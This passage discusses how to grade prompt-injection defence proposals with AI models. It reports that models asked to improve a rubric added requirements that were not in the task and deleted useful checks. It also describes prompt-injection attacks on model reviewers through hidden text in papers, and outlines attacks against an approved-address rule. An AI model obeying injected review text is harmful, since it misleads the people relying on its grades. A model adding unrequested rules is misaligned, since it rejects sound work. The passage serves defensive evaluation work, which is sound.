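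Asking a model to improve the rubric can make it worse. When Asgari and colleagues did this, the model added requirements that were not in the task, such as advice on fixing the problems, and the share of correct reports that passed fell from 97% to 6%. Across all the revisions they analysed, models deleted 186 checks. Of these, 78 had caught a flaw that no other check caught, and only two had ever failed a correct report.

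A safer approach is to keep a collection of old proposals whose outcomes are known and rescore them after every revision of the rubric. The collection needs sound defences as well as broken ones. Asgari and colleagues calculate that one of their rubrics, which failed nearly every report, would be 89% accurate on a collection in which 90% of the reports were flawed. Graders should therefore track separately how many sound proposals the rubric accepts and how many broken ones it rejects.

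The graders need testing too. *Tampered ML* (2026) tests models on pairs of experiment proposals, the original and a copy with a deliberately damaged method. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes planting 100 errors in ten psychology papers. The first errors were too easy to find, and making good ones required deleting text as well as inserting mistakes. Different models caught different errors, which is a reason to use several. For defence proposals, a tester could delete the sentence saying that the assistant can't operate the approval screen, then check whether the grader notices that an injected instruction might now approve the stranger's address.

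A proposal is untrusted text, and its author can try prompt injection on the grader. In *Give a Positive Review Only* (2025), text hidden in papers pushed a model reviewer's average rating to 10.00. When the reviewer checked for injections first, the average fell to 7.27. Attacks adapted to a defence of this kind raised the average from 7.06 to 8.11. Grading one criterion at a time may help. *RubricReviewer* (2026) reports that a planted demand for acceptance raised the average rating by only 0.02 with this method, compared with 0.10 to 1.03 for other systems. However, the demand was the same in every paper, and nobody had adapted it to the method. A person should at least read any proposal that a model scores highly.

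### New designs with no test results

The approved-address rule lost three points because nobody had tested it. A large company can pay for adaptive testing before it submits a proposal, but a student with a better idea may not be able to, so the rubric could favour well-funded but mediocre defences.

One remedy is to mark the testing criterion "untested" and score the proposal out of 18. The approved-address rule would then score 15 out of 18, or 83%, instead of 15 out of 21, or 71%. The label has to stay beside the score, or developers could improve their percentage by avoiding tests. The proposal should also include a test plan, and nobody should rely on the defence to protect anything valuable until someone has run those tests.

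The test plan has to suit the defence's design. Testers would learn little from rewording the stranger's email a thousand times if the code never reads it. Narisetty and colleagues point out that when a defence limits the system's actions, an attacker must instead find a way to cause harm within the rules. For the approved-address rule, testers could try to have the invoice sent to an approved contact who should not see it, or persuade the user to approve an address that differs from the accountant's by one letter.
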